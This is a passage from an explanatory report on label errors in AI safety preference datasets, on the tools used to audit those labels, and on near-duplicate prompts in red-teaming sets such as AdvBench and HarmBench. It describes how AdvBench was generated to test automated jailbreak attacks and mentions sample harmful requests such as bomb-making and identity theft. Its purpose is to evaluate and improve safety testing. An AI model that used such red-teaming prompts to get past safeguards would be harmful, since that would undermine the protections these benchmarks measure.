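| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

About 0.3% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF have inverted safety labels, according to figures from Kumar and colleagues, who nevertheless describe the dataset's safety labels as "effectively inverted". In nearly all the other pairs that failed the filter, both answers were unsafe, which is likely when untrained models are asked for help with crimes. The labels on those pairs can be correct under the dataset's rule. The example Kumar and colleagues give, a question about hiding a licence plate to steal petrol, is one of the rare inverted pairs.

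For HH-RLHF, they explain that "rejected" means less helpful, so the rejected answer is often the safer one. That is true of the helpfulness part, about 73% of the dataset. Their example is a request for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, where the chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a refusal. But Chehbouni and colleagues list the same request among the prompts from the harmlessness part, where workers had to pick the more harmful answer. If the pair comes from that part, labeling the refusal "rejected" looks like a real error.

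### Why 6.6% and 43.7% can both describe HH-RLHF

GPT-4o-mini judged 6.6% of the chosen answers in HH-RLHF unsafe, while the human auditors found 43.7% harmful. The largest difference between the two studies is probably their samples. The audit covered only the harmlessness part, where workers were trying to provoke harmful responses. The filtering study used all conversations with a single exchange. Its 49,388 pairs exceed the roughly 44,850 in the harmlessness part, so it must include ordinary requests for help.

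If single-exchange conversations are equally common in both parts, about 26% of the filtered pairs come from the harmlessness part. If every unsafe answer also came from that part, the rate of unsafe answers there would be about 25%, nearly four times the published 6.6% but still well below 43.7%.

The filtering study's restriction to single exchanges probably explains some of the remaining gap. Workers steered each conversation towards harm, so the worst material tends to come in later turns, which the study left out. The auditors read whole conversations. Their definition of "harmful" applies to the last answer, but an annotator who has just read three bad replies may judge the fourth more severely.

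The definitions also differ. GPT-4o-mini checked for four kinds of content. The auditors asked whether the chatbot had gone along with any kind of provocation, including questions about theft, pranks and private addresses, some of which a model might not classify as dangerous. Both methods would treat an answer like "I don't understand" as harmless, so most of the 44.5% of answers that the audit found unhelpful would pass the filter as safe.

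GPT-4o-mini also misses some harm. Kumar and colleagues compared it with human annotators on 200 other answers, half of which it had called safe and half unsafe. It agreed with them on 93%, but 13 of the 100 answers it had called safe were harmful, and one of the 100 it had called unsafe was not. If 13% of the answers it called safe in HH-RLHF were also harmful, the 6.6% would rise to about 19%. The real correction is probably smaller, because those 200 answers all responded to prompts from safety tests, while HH-RLHF also includes answers on topics such as recipes, which are less likely to be harmful.

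### When a relative label is enough

Relative labels are valid for training a reward model, which is what Anthropic collected them for. A reward model gives each answer a score, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred is 73% whether the scores are 2 and 1 or −8 and −9. A pair of harmful answers is therefore useful training data, because it shows which features make an answer worse. Other pairs show that a refusal is better than either harmful answer. The 2026 filter removed every pair without a safe answer, which discarded the information in the harmful pairs.

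The results support this defence. Bai and colleagues' reward model picked the better answer 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another team had reported that humans averaged 75% on that test. The reward model also gave lower scores to chatbot replies that annotators of a different dataset had marked harmful. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that models trained on both parts of the data were significantly more harmless. Even the critical audit found that its small models went from refusing almost no unsafe prompts to refusing about half of them.

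The defence covers the ranking of answers but not the point at which an answer becomes acceptable. Adding 100 to every score leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so the pairs can't establish a score above which an answer is safe. Ji and colleagues solved this by using their absolute labels to train a separate "cost model", which scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. When people later rated answers for safety, zero matched the boundary between their safe and unsafe ratings. HH-RLHF has no absolute labels, so a developer who wants a cut-off needs another source for it.

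The labels also don't support training a model to imitate the chosen answers. The audit's models first learned to copy those answers, a common step before DPO. This step treats every chosen answer as an example to follow, however bad it is, and by the audit's count about 88% of the chosen answers in the harmlessness part were harmful or unhelpful. Some of the apologetic confusion in the trained models may come from this step more than from the comparisons. The experiment can't separate the two effects because every model went through both steps.

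The defence fails when someone splits the pairs and uses the chosen answers as "safe" examples and the rejected ones as "unsafe", which creates a policy mismatch. If a developer trained a guard model this way on the pairs that Kumar and colleagues examined, 82% of the "safe" examples from PKU-SafeRLHF would be unsafe and 87% of the "unsafe" examples from HH-RLHF would be safe, according to GPT-4o-mini.

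Like a reward model, DPO needs only the comparison. Kumar and colleagues needed more because of how they ordered their training data. They called a pair easy if the untrained model's answer resembled the chosen answer more than the rejected one, assuming that this resemblance made the model's answer safer. When both answers in a pair are harmful, resembling the chosen one doesn't indicate safety. Filtering was a reasonable choice for their method, but their experiments don't show that it improves DPO in general, because every model they trained on these two datasets used only the pairs left after filtering.

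## How are wrong labels found, and how reliable are the methods?

Most safety datasets are too large for anyone to recheck by hand, so auditors use software to pick out suspicious labels and check only those. Some tools compare each label with the labels of similar texts. Others measure whether a similar example makes a language model less likely to predict the recorded label. A third kind looks for questions on which several strong models all give answers that differ from the answer key. Each approach finds errors faster than random checking but misses most of them. Only the comparison with strong models has flagged more wrong labels than right ones, and it did so on a test of knowledge.

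### Comparing a label with its neighbours

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, introduced Docta, a free tool that looks for labels that don't fit those of similar texts. It assumes that texts with similar meanings have the same true label. If a conversation about growing tomatoes has the label "unsafe" and the conversations most like it have the label "safe", the first label is suspicious. Docta works in four steps:

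1. A small language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Docta finds each text's two nearest neighbours and compares the three labels.
3. From how often such labels agree, it estimates the noise transition matrix, T. The entry in row i and column j is the chance that an item whose true class is i carries the label j.
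4. It scores each label by how well it matches the labels of nearby texts, ranks the scores, and flags the lowest. T determines how many it flags.

The third step allows Docta to estimate error rates without knowing any true labels. Suppose half the texts in a dataset are truly safe, and annotators mislabel 10% of each class. Two neighbours with the same true class have different labels when exactly one label is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Docta measures this disagreement and, assuming that most labels are right, calculates the 10% error rate from it. Among 1,000 texts labelled "safe", it would then flag the 100 that fit their neighbours worst.

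In real data, annotators may mislabel safe texts more often than unsafe ones, and nobody knows the true share of unsafe texts. Docta must therefore estimate two error rates and that share, which takes three measurements: how often one text is labelled "unsafe", how often two neighbours both are, and how often three are.

Zhu and colleagues summarise T in a single credibility score:

credibility = 1 − ‖T − I‖ / √(2K)

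K is the number of classes, and I is the identity matrix, which T would equal if every label were right. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In BeaverTails, Docta estimated that 15.4% of truly safe conversations had the label "unsafe" and 11.1% of truly unsafe ones had the label "safe". The calculation is:

- ‖T − I‖ = √(0.154² + 0.154² + 0.111² + 0.111²) = 0.268
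- √(2K) = √4 = 2
- credibility = 1 − 0.268 / 2 = 0.866

A score of 1 would mean perfect labels. A score of 0.5 can mean that the labels are no better than coin flips.

### What Docta flagged

Docta flagged an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 datasets, from 2.22% for obscenity in online comments to 15.11% for Anthropic's harmlessness data. Zhu and colleagues call these label errors but note that people had not fully verified them. Seven of the 11 datasets contain the same two million comments, from the Civil Comments collection, with each dataset labelled for a different trait. Without the two Anthropic datasets, which have the highest rates, the average falls to about 4.5%.

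The high rate in the harmlessness data came mainly from how the team prepared the data. The team split each HH-RLHF pair and labelled the less harmful conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful". The resulting dataset's credibility score was 50.0 out of 100, which the paper attributes primarily to the splitting, because both conversations in a pair can be harmful. The splitting probably also distorted the neighbour search. The two conversations in a pair often differ only in the last reply, so a conversation's nearest neighbour may be the other half of its pair, which always has the opposite label. When the team kept the pairs together and asked which half was worse, Docta flagged only 5.4%.

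Something similar happened with Anthropic's red-team conversations, where Docta flagged 12.36%. The original annotators gave each conversation one harm score and didn't judge its exchanges separately, but the Docta team applied that score to every exchange. In one flagged "error", a user asks for help with a plan and the chatbot asks what kind of help. The exchange is harmless, but it is probably labeled "harmful" because of what came later in the conversation.

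### How many of the flagged labels were wrong

In-house annotators reviewed 1,000 comments from Civil Comments whose toxicity labels Docta had flagged and 1,000 chosen at random from those it had not flagged. They found 415 wrong labels in the flagged group and 189 in the other.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that Docta detected 68.71% of the errors (415 of 604). That is true of this sample, where Docta had flagged half the comments, but it flagged only 4.82% of the full dataset. If the sample's error rates for flagged and unflagged comments hold across the full dataset, about 2% of all comments have wrong labels that Docta flagged, and about 18% have wrong labels that it missed. Docta would then have found only about 10% of the errors.

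The annotators agreed with the original label on 585 of the 1,000 flagged comments, so by their judgement, automatically replacing every flagged label would add more errors than it removed.

A second check was much more favourable. The team sampled 200 items from each of three datasets, and a person judged them after reading ChatGPT's explanations. Cleaning raised the share of correct labels from 91.01% to 95.26% for toxicity, from 89.33% to 95.88% for BeaverTails and from 91.51% to 96.63% for SafeRLHF, an earlier dataset from the group that released PKU-SafeRLHF.

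The two checks are hard to reconcile. Docta would have to be right about 94% of the time to gain 4.25 points on toxicity by changing 4.82% of the labels, but it was right only 41.5% of the time in the first check. In SafeRLHF, accuracy rose by 5.12 points even though Docta changed only 4.46% of the dataset's labels, so the sample must have contained a larger share of changed labels than the full dataset. Chance can affect results from samples this small, and reading ChatGPT's opinion first may have influenced the judge. The first check is better evidence of how often a flag is right because it used more comments, including 1,000 flagged ones.

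Models trained on the cleaned comments agreed more with the in-house annotators. On the 2,000 rechecked comments, F1 rose from 47 to 54 for the older language model BERT and from 41 to 55 for GPT-2, also an older model. This doesn't show that most of the changes were right. About 90% of the sampled changes turned "non-toxic" into "toxic", so the retrained models probably flagged more comments, which can raise F1 even if many of the new labels are wrong.

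The estimated matrix can also be very inaccurate. For toxicity, Docta estimated that 29.7% of truly non-toxic comments and 77.3% of truly toxic ones were labeled "toxic". At least 29.7% of all comments would then have that label, however many were truly toxic, but only 14% do. The matrix therefore can't describe the whole dataset, though it might describe a sample with a higher share of toxic comments.

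Some of the published corrections are also doubtful. In BeaverTails, Docta changed instructions for siphoning petrol from "unsafe" to "safe", but changed a description of lock-picking tools from "safe" to "unsafe". In SafeRLHF, it gave a "safe" label to an answer that blamed mercury in vaccines for autism before adding that no scientific evidence supported the link. Texts on similar topics can need different labels, since a refusal and a set of instructions can answer the same question in much the same words.

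### Testing a label with a similar example

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, also used neighbours, but showed them to a language model as examples. The team, from Google, audited 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs from HH-RLHF. For each pair, the model Qwen3.5-9B read the conversation and both answers, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the answer that the annotator had chosen. They then placed a similar pair, with its label, at the start of the prompt and measured the probability again:

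influence = log P(label | example, pair) − log P(label | pair)

If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 60% without the example and 20% with it, the influence is ln(0.2 / 0.6), or about −1.1. A strongly negative value suggests that the two labels follow different rules. The researchers repeated this with each pair's 15 nearest neighbours and averaged the results. Because some topics produce larger shifts than others, they then compared each pair's average with its neighbours' averages.

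The method is named after the Shapley value, which in game theory measures a player's average contribution across all possible teams. With 15 neighbours there are 32,768 possible sets, so the researchers tested each neighbour alone. On another dataset, this shortcut's rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with those from a fuller estimate that tested many sets.

The audit flagged 8,500 training pairs (5.3%) with unusually high or low averages. A low average means that similar examples made the label much less likely. A high average usually means that the model initially gave the label such a low probability that the examples could only raise it.

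The researchers then had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro review each flagged pair alongside the neighbour that had lowered its label's probability most, and judge whether either label was wrong. Gemini judged the flagged pair's label wrong in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for randomly chosen pairs. The gain over random checking was larger on HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers rated for helpfulness, where Gemini confirmed errors in 18 of 70 flagged cases and 4 of 70 unflagged ones.

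Gemini flagged 3,873 labels in the HH-RLHF training data as faulty, including some among the neighbours. If 14.9% of the whole training split is faulty by Gemini's standard, there are about 24,000 such labels, and the audit found roughly 16% of them.

Gemini's instructions ranked harmlessness above helpfulness, but the workers who labelled the helpfulness part, which is most of HH-RLHF, had to pick the more helpful answer. Some of the labels Gemini rejected may therefore reflect the different instructions rather than labelling errors. Gemini's input also included the annotator's choice, and no person rechecked its judgments.

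At least one published case looks like a real error. A user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is safe to drive. The annotator preferred an answer that suggests trying to drive first as a test over one that recommends a bus or an Uber. The preferred answer is hard to defend as either more helpful or less harmful.

### When arbitrators disagree

In the test split, Song and colleagues flagged 450 pairs, and Gemini confirmed 191 errors. They then gave the same pairs to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The error count for the same 450 pairs therefore varies fivefold depending on how many models must agree.

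Each pair of arbitrator models agreed on 60–68% of cases, but much of that agreement is due to chance. Gemini judged the label wrong in 38% of cases, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. Models that picked cases at random at those rates would agree about 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa is about 0.2, well below the 0.50 between auditors in the manual HH-RLHF audit.

Gemini and Llama must often have objected to different labels, which doesn't fit Song and colleagues' explanation that the models differ mainly in how strict they are before they call a label wrong. If strictness were the only difference, the two models would have agreed on about 97% of cases, because their overall rates are so close.

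Other evidence suggests many of the confirmed errors are real. The researchers asked three models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, which answer was better. The models rejected the human label on 35–39% of all test pairs, 73–83% of the errors Gemini confirmed and 87–95% of the 38 unanimous ones. But they also rejected it on 53–61% of the flagged pairs Gemini had cleared. Part of the higher rejection rate therefore comes from how the audit selected its cases, which relied on scores from a Qwen model.

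### Small gains from retraining

Song and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on several versions of the HH-RLHF training data and measured how often it ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one in the test split:

| Training data | Accuracy on the original test labels |
|---|---|
| Original | 68.45% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% |
| All flagged pairs deleted, without an arbitrator | 68.79% |
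| Reversed labels flipped, pairs of faulty records deleted | 68.96% |

The largest gain was 0.51 points, or about 44 more correct answers out of 8,535. The model scored 68.54% before this training, so training on the original data had not helped by this measure. A second run with the flipped labels, on an earlier version of the training software, reached only 68.55%.

In a further test, the researchers resumed training from a shared checkpoint five times with the original data and five times with the repaired data. The average gain from the repaired data was only 0.15 points on the whole test split with corrected labels. On the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed, the gain was 3.62 points, and every run with repaired data beat every run with the original data. Because Gemini chose the corrections in both the training and test splits, part of this larger gain may come from learning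 Gemini's preferences.

The errors could still be harmful despite these results, because the audit changed or removed only about 2% of the training pairs and, by the estimate above, missed most of the faulty ones.

### When strong models reject the answer key

Multiple-choice tests allow a simpler check. If many strong models choose the same answer and the key has a different one, the key may be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this in December 2026 on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge rather than safety. Students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) attributes some errors to copying mistakes, such as a key that lists C where the source lists B.

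Yue and Vance used twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. The key was wrong on 63 of these questions, and the other six remained unresolved. The models were right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different option from the models on the other.

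One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. The answer key listed both as falling. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the textbook answer, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself.

At least 91% of the flagged keys were therefore wrong, a far higher share than in the audits of safety data. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had found 34 of the 63, so those don't depend on Yue and Vance's judgement. But the unanimous vote missed 51 (60%) of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among these questions. The vote misses an error if even one model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Models may also have memorised wrong keys, since MMLU has been public for years.

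The method works well on MMLU partly because current models know most of the answers. On harder questions, models can all make the same mistake. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight model-written answers to each of many medical questions. When all eight agreed, their answer contradicted the key on 13–22% of questions in three standard tests and on 79% in the hardest test. An auditor who treated every such conflict as an error in the key would replace many correct labels with wrong ones.

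Showing the models evidence against their unanimous answers helps to separate wrong answers from correct ones, but it misses most of the wrong ones. The models dropped 14–27% of their wrong unanimous answers and 3–6% of their correct ones.

*From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong according to the answer key. On 94 of them, at least eight models chose the same answer. A model-based review classified the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous on 65 of the 107, but no clinician checked the verdicts. One question was whether counting ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and a hormone test. The key's answer is "maybe", but all twelve models answered "yes". Whether that key is wrong depends on how much evidence a "yes" requires.

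Small manual checks also show why agreement is only a reason to recheck a question. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspicious questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It found independent evidence that one had a wrong answer key. Another was ambiguous, and the third repeated one of its answer options.

### Why several models can count as two

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a wrong label if the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this on MMStar, a test for models that read images. When two models both gave an answer that differed from the key, they picked the same one in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% by chance. Some of that overlap could come from wrong keys, since two models that both answered correctly would then be counted as making the same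 mistake. The researchers call the 134 questions on which the models unanimously disagreed with the key "candidates" rather than confirmed errors.

For safety labels, the most relevant evidence comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested six leading models as judges on PKU-SafeRLHF. On average, a single judge matched the dataset's preference label 68% of the time. A majority vote of all six matched it 67.3% of the time, so the extra judges added nothing. The average correlation between their errors was 0.41. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

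6 / (1 + 5 × 0.41) ≈ 2

Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent. On RewardBench, another set of preference pairs, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. Mixing leading models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, reduced the correlation to 0.07. But the open-weight judges were less accurate on RewardBench, so including them somewhat lowers a panel's quality.

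These correlations are calculated as if the dataset's labels were all correct. In PKU-SafeRLHF, some of the shared "errors" may be cases where the models were right, or where they applied the same policy and the annotators applied a different one. A textbook can show that an answer about GDP is wrong, but twelve models could agree on a safety label because their developers trained them to follow similar rules.

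### Precision, cost and blind spots

The table compares the main audits. Their rates come from different datasets and judges, so they show how each audit performed but don't rank the methods.

| Audit | Flagged cases judged wrong | Final judge | Share of errors found | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, toxicity labels in Civil Comments | 415 of 1,000 (42%) | In-house annotators | About 10%, estimated from the human check | Embedding the texts and comparing neighbours |
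| Song and colleagues, HH-RLHF training split | 2,750 of 8,485 anchors (32%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 16%, estimated from random anchors | 9.7 hours on one A100 chip and 8,500 Gemini verdicts |
| Yue and Vance, MMLU | 63 of 69 (91%) | MMLU-Redux reviewers and the researchers | 40% of the errors that MMLU-Redux had found | About 65,000 model answers |

Docta requires the fewest resources because it trains no model and needs no arbitrator, but reviewers still have to check its flags. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it saves about 90% of the human work of finding toxic comments labeled "non-toxic", assuming that 3% of all comments have this error. When they checked unflagged comments, they found errors of some kind in 18.9% of them. At that rate, a reviewer would find errors about twice as fast in flagged comments as in unflagged ones, which saves roughly half the work.

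The HH-RLHF audit takes more resources but still avoids sending all 160,800 pairs to an arbitrator. It ranks records only moderately well, placing a faulty record above a sound one 66% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Ranking records by how badly a partly trained model fits them did slightly better, at 71%, with similar compute. But it requires training on the faulty data first, so it can't replace an audit before training.

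Any method that relies on the labels it audits is poor at finding consistent errors. If annotators marked every conversation about drugs as unsafe because of the user's question, regardless of the chatbot's reply, the neighbouring labels would all agree and Docta would flag none of them. Using a trained classifier instead can make the problem worse, because the classifier may learn the errors.

Looking for labels that a model disagrees with can miss most of the errors. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 labels in a dataset of scanned documents and found about 10.5% wrong. The best published model still matches 98.8% of the test labels, so it must have learned to reproduce most of the errors. Even if the 1.2% it disagrees with were all wrong, they would make up only about a ninth of the errors, assuming that the test labels are as faulty as the rest.

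Rare items create the opposite problem. A question about an unusual poison may have no close neighbours, so a tool compares it with questions on other topics and wrongly flags the difference as an error. Deleting such items would remove the unusual cases that a safety dataset needs. Song and colleagues therefore protected from deletion any prompt that was among the 15 nearest neighbours of at most one other record. The rule covered 2,409 prompts, but only about 150 were in the flagged pairs and so at risk of deletion. Gemini had judged 39 of the protected labels wrong.

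### What human review adds

People can check whether a method misses errors by reviewing items it didn't flag, which the method can't measure by itself. Reviewers of Civil Comments read 1,000 unflagged comments, and their judgements imply an error rate of about 20%. Without this review, the 4.82% that Docta flagged might have been mistaken for the error rate. Having a model check random samples is less informative, because it may overlook the same errors in both flagged and unflagged items.

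Reviewers can also write labeling rules that a dataset lacks. No definitions of the scanned-document dataset's 16 categories had been published, so Larson and Leach had to write their own before they could call a label wrong. They found error rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Safety datasets without detailed guidelines, such as BeaverTails, need the same step.

Human verdicts can be wrong. The two checks of Docta estimated that about 20% and 9% of toxicity labels in Civil Comments were wrong, although people made the final decision in both. Requiring several reviewers to agree, as the CourtGuard audit did, protects against one person's opinion but leaves some real errors in place.

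Estimating an error rate this way is much cheaper than correcting a whole dataset. Zhu and colleagues report that Jigsaw, which released Civil Comments, paid 1.5 cents per judgement, and that ten judgements for every label cost about $2 million. At that price, having three people judge each of 1,000 random comments for toxicity would cost $45. If about 10% of the labels were wrong by those reviewers' standard, the sample would estimate the error rate to within roughly two percentage points. Expert reviewers would cost far more per label, but a larger dataset would not need a larger sample.

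## How often do red-teaming prompt sets repeat themselves?

Many of the 520 requests in AdvBench, one of the most widely used red-teaming prompt sets, are near-duplicates. One team that merged them was left with 207 requests, and another with 58. HarmBench and other later sets contain far fewer repeats. Few prompts appear word for word in more than one set, but some pairs of sets rank models so similarly that running both adds little. Repeats make a test less precise than its size suggests and give extra weight to the repeated requests.

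### A language model wrote AdvBench

Zou, Wang and colleagues built AdvBench to test an automated method for getting chatbots to comply with harmful requests (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023). They wrote 50 requests by hand. In each round, they showed five of these, picked at random, to the chatbot Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored and asked it for ten new ones. The paper describes 500 requests, but the file that later researchers use has 520.

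At ten requests a round, 500 requests take about 50 rounds, so each hand-written example would have appeared in about five rounds. As Zou and colleagues describe the process, the chatbot saw only the five examples in each round, not its own earlier output, so it could repeat a request from an earlier round. They describe no later step to remove repeats. Two of the 15 requests printed in the paper are near-duplicates. One asks for a tutorial on committing identity theft, and the other asks for step-by-step instructions for stealing someone's identity.

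Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520 prompts. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red-teaming research, calls AdvBench repetitive and notes that some researchers remove duplicates before using it. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner described AdvBench prompts that differed only superficially. Another said that most of the harmful actions in BeaverTails were rewordings of the same action.

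### Counting near-duplicates

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench. They turned each prompt into an embedding, the kind of list of numbers that Docta also uses to find similar texts, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair:

similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A · B multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and close to 0 if they have little in common. Golchin and Wetter set a threshold and counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt in the same dataset reached that threshold.

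| Similarity threshold | AdvBench prompts with at least one match |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | About 89% |
| 0.90 | Over 70% |
| 0.95 | Over 45% |
| 0.99 | Over 11% |

The count depends heavily on the similarity threshold, and no threshold is correct in itself. A similarity of 0.9 doesn't mean that two prompts share 90% of their words. Golchin and Wetter describe matches at 0.99 as almost exact copies. They chose 0.9 as their cut-off because prompts above it had similar sentence structures and the same malicious intent. At 0.85, some matches may be different requests with the same wording around them. Many AdvBench prompts share an opening, which raises their similarity whatever comes next. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that they expected to reduce this effect. The measure can also miss repeats that use quite different words.

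Golchin and Wetter ran the same test on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems, to show how often an ordinary dataset repeats itself. They drew random samples of the same size as each safety dataset, because a larger dataset offers more chances for a match (520 prompts form 134,940 pairs, while 200 form only 19,900). At a threshold of 0.85, 89% of AdvBench had a match, compared with about 6% of the 520 maths problems. Of the 200 "standard" requests in HarmBench, which need no accompanying text or image, 16% had a match, compared with 3.5% of 200 maths problems.

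HarmBench is a better comparison for AdvBench than GSM8K is. A GSM8K maths problem usually runs to several sentences with its own names, objects and numbers, while an AdvBench request is a single sentence with a stock opening. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) modelled HarmBench's standard requests on AdvBench and a similar set from a 2023 competition. Merging duplicates at 0.9 reduced AdvBench from 520 requests to 207 but removed none of the 200 HarmBench requests, so short harmful requests don't have to be as alike as those in AdvBench.

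The repeats in AdvBench are also unevenly spread. If slightly more than 70% of the prompts have a match at 0.9, about 150 have none, and the other 370 must form the remaining 57 or so groups, with an average of six or seven prompts each.

Mazeika and colleagues combined manual checks with software that compares meanings, and found only 58 unique behaviours in AdvBench, far fewer than 207. A person can recognise that two differently worded requests are for the same thing, but must decide how broadly to define "the same thing". Hacking into a government database and hacking into a corporate network could count as one behaviour or two. The gap between 58 and 207 probably comes mostly from such decisions.

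### What repetition does to a score

The formula that converted six AI judges with similar errors into about two independent ones also works for near-duplicate prompts. It converts them into an effective sample size, the number of unrelated prompts that would give an equally precise result:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number in each cluster of near-duplicates, and r is the correlation between results within a cluster. If r is 0, every prompt counts in full. If r is 1, all the prompts in a cluster give the same result, so each cluster counts as one prompt.

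Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts formed clusters of four, and the correlation r between the safety of answers within a cluster was 0.9. The effective sample size would be 520 / (1 + 3 × 0.9), or about 140. If 5% of the model's answers were unsafe overall, then after one unsafe answer, each of the other prompts in that cluster would have about a 90% chance of getting one too.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n_eff), where p is the share of unsafe answers. At 5%, it grows from 1.9 percentage points with 520 unrelated prompts to 3.6 with 140. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 8.6%, instead of 3.1% to 6.9%. Other assumptions give different results:

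| Cluster size | r | Effective sample size | Margin at a 5% unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repeats) | – | 520 | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 0.5 | 208 | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 0.9 | 140 | 3.6 points |
| 9 | 0.9 | 63 | 5.4 points |

The last row roughly matches the count of 58 unique behaviours, which implies about nine prompts for each. The count of 207 implies an average of only 2.5 prompts per cluster, but the formula assumes clusters of equal size, and large clusters reduce the effective sample size more than that average suggests. For unequal clusters, m should be the cluster size averaged over prompts rather than over clusters. With 150 single prompts and 57 clusters of six or seven, m is about 4.9 and the effective sample size is about 115.

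All these figures rest on assumed values of r. The real value depends on the model and the test. If small changes in wording often change a model's answer, r is lower and the near-duplicates are more useful, because they test whether the model is consistent.

Repetition can also change a model's score. A model that answered all 24 requests for bomb-making instructions and refused everything else would have an unsafe rate of 4.6% on AdvBench. If those 24 counted as one request in the merged set of 207, its rate would be 0.5%. The higher rate comes from counting one serious weakness 24 times. Golchin and Wetter warn that a small sample from AdvBench may include several prompts from one group, which would make a method that handles that group well look better than it is.

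### How later sets avoided repeats

Later sets relied more on people. Several HarmBench authors wrote requests by hand, guided by a summary of AI companies' usage policies. HarmBench also sets aside 100 of its 510 requests for development and forbids developers to tune attacks or defences on the other 410. The ban covers requests with the same meaning, so that developers don't tune on paraphrases of the test.

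Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, complained that many existing sets contained duplicates and requests that no model could fulfil. They made sure that all 100 requests in their set, which covers ten categories, were unique. Souly and colleagues did the same for the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, which has at least 50 prompts in each of six categories. They also checked that leading models refused every prompt and that a person could easily judge the answers.

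A smaller prompt set without repeats can give a more precise estimate than a larger one with many. At a 5% unsafe rate, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points for StrongREJECT's 313 prompts if they are unrelated, and 3.6 points for AdvBench if its prompts fall into clusters of four. But removing duplicates can't make up for a very small set, and the margin for JailbreakBench's 100 requests is about 4.3 points.

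These sets also reuse requests from earlier ones. Chao and colleagues took 18% of their requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench or the earlier competition. About 10% of StrongREJECT comes from AdvBench. A developer who reports results on all of these sets therefore counts some requests more than once.

### Copies across datasets

Exact copies make up only a small part of the combined sets. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) merged 1,973 prompts from five sources: AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful). Removing prompts that appeared in more than one source cut the total by 27, or 1.4%, to 1,946. Golchin and Wetter counted 25 StrongREJECT prompts taken directly from AdvBench, which would explain nearly all of the 27.

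The combined set still contained AdvBench's internal repeats. Golchin and Wetter counted roughly 300 such prompts, more than ten times the number of copies across sources. Anyone merging datasets therefore needs to look for near-duplicates within each one as well as exact copies between them.

Overlap between training and test data is more serious, because a model may do well on prompts it has already seen without handling new ones any better. *REACT* (2026), which describes a method for steering a model's reasoning, checks for this in detail. The paper excluded 40 StrongREJECT prompts that had been used to design the method and tested on the other 273. It found no exact overlap between these 273 prompts and the training data, but two of them also appeared in a second test set derived from SORRY-Bench. The method's two training sets shared 88 prompts.

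The check looked for identical text after minor clean-up, so it would miss paraphrases. The developers partly dealt with this by separating their results by source. Because the SORRY-Bench prompts and the training data had related origins, the developers based their claim about unfamiliar prompts on StrongREJECT alone.

Guard models are particularly prone to overlap between training and test prompts because their developers combine many public datasets. For example, the data FutureAGI assembled for its Protect model included the test portion of WildGuardMix. If any of those prompts were used for training, the model's score on that test would overstate how well it handles new prompts.

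### Different prompts, similar rankings

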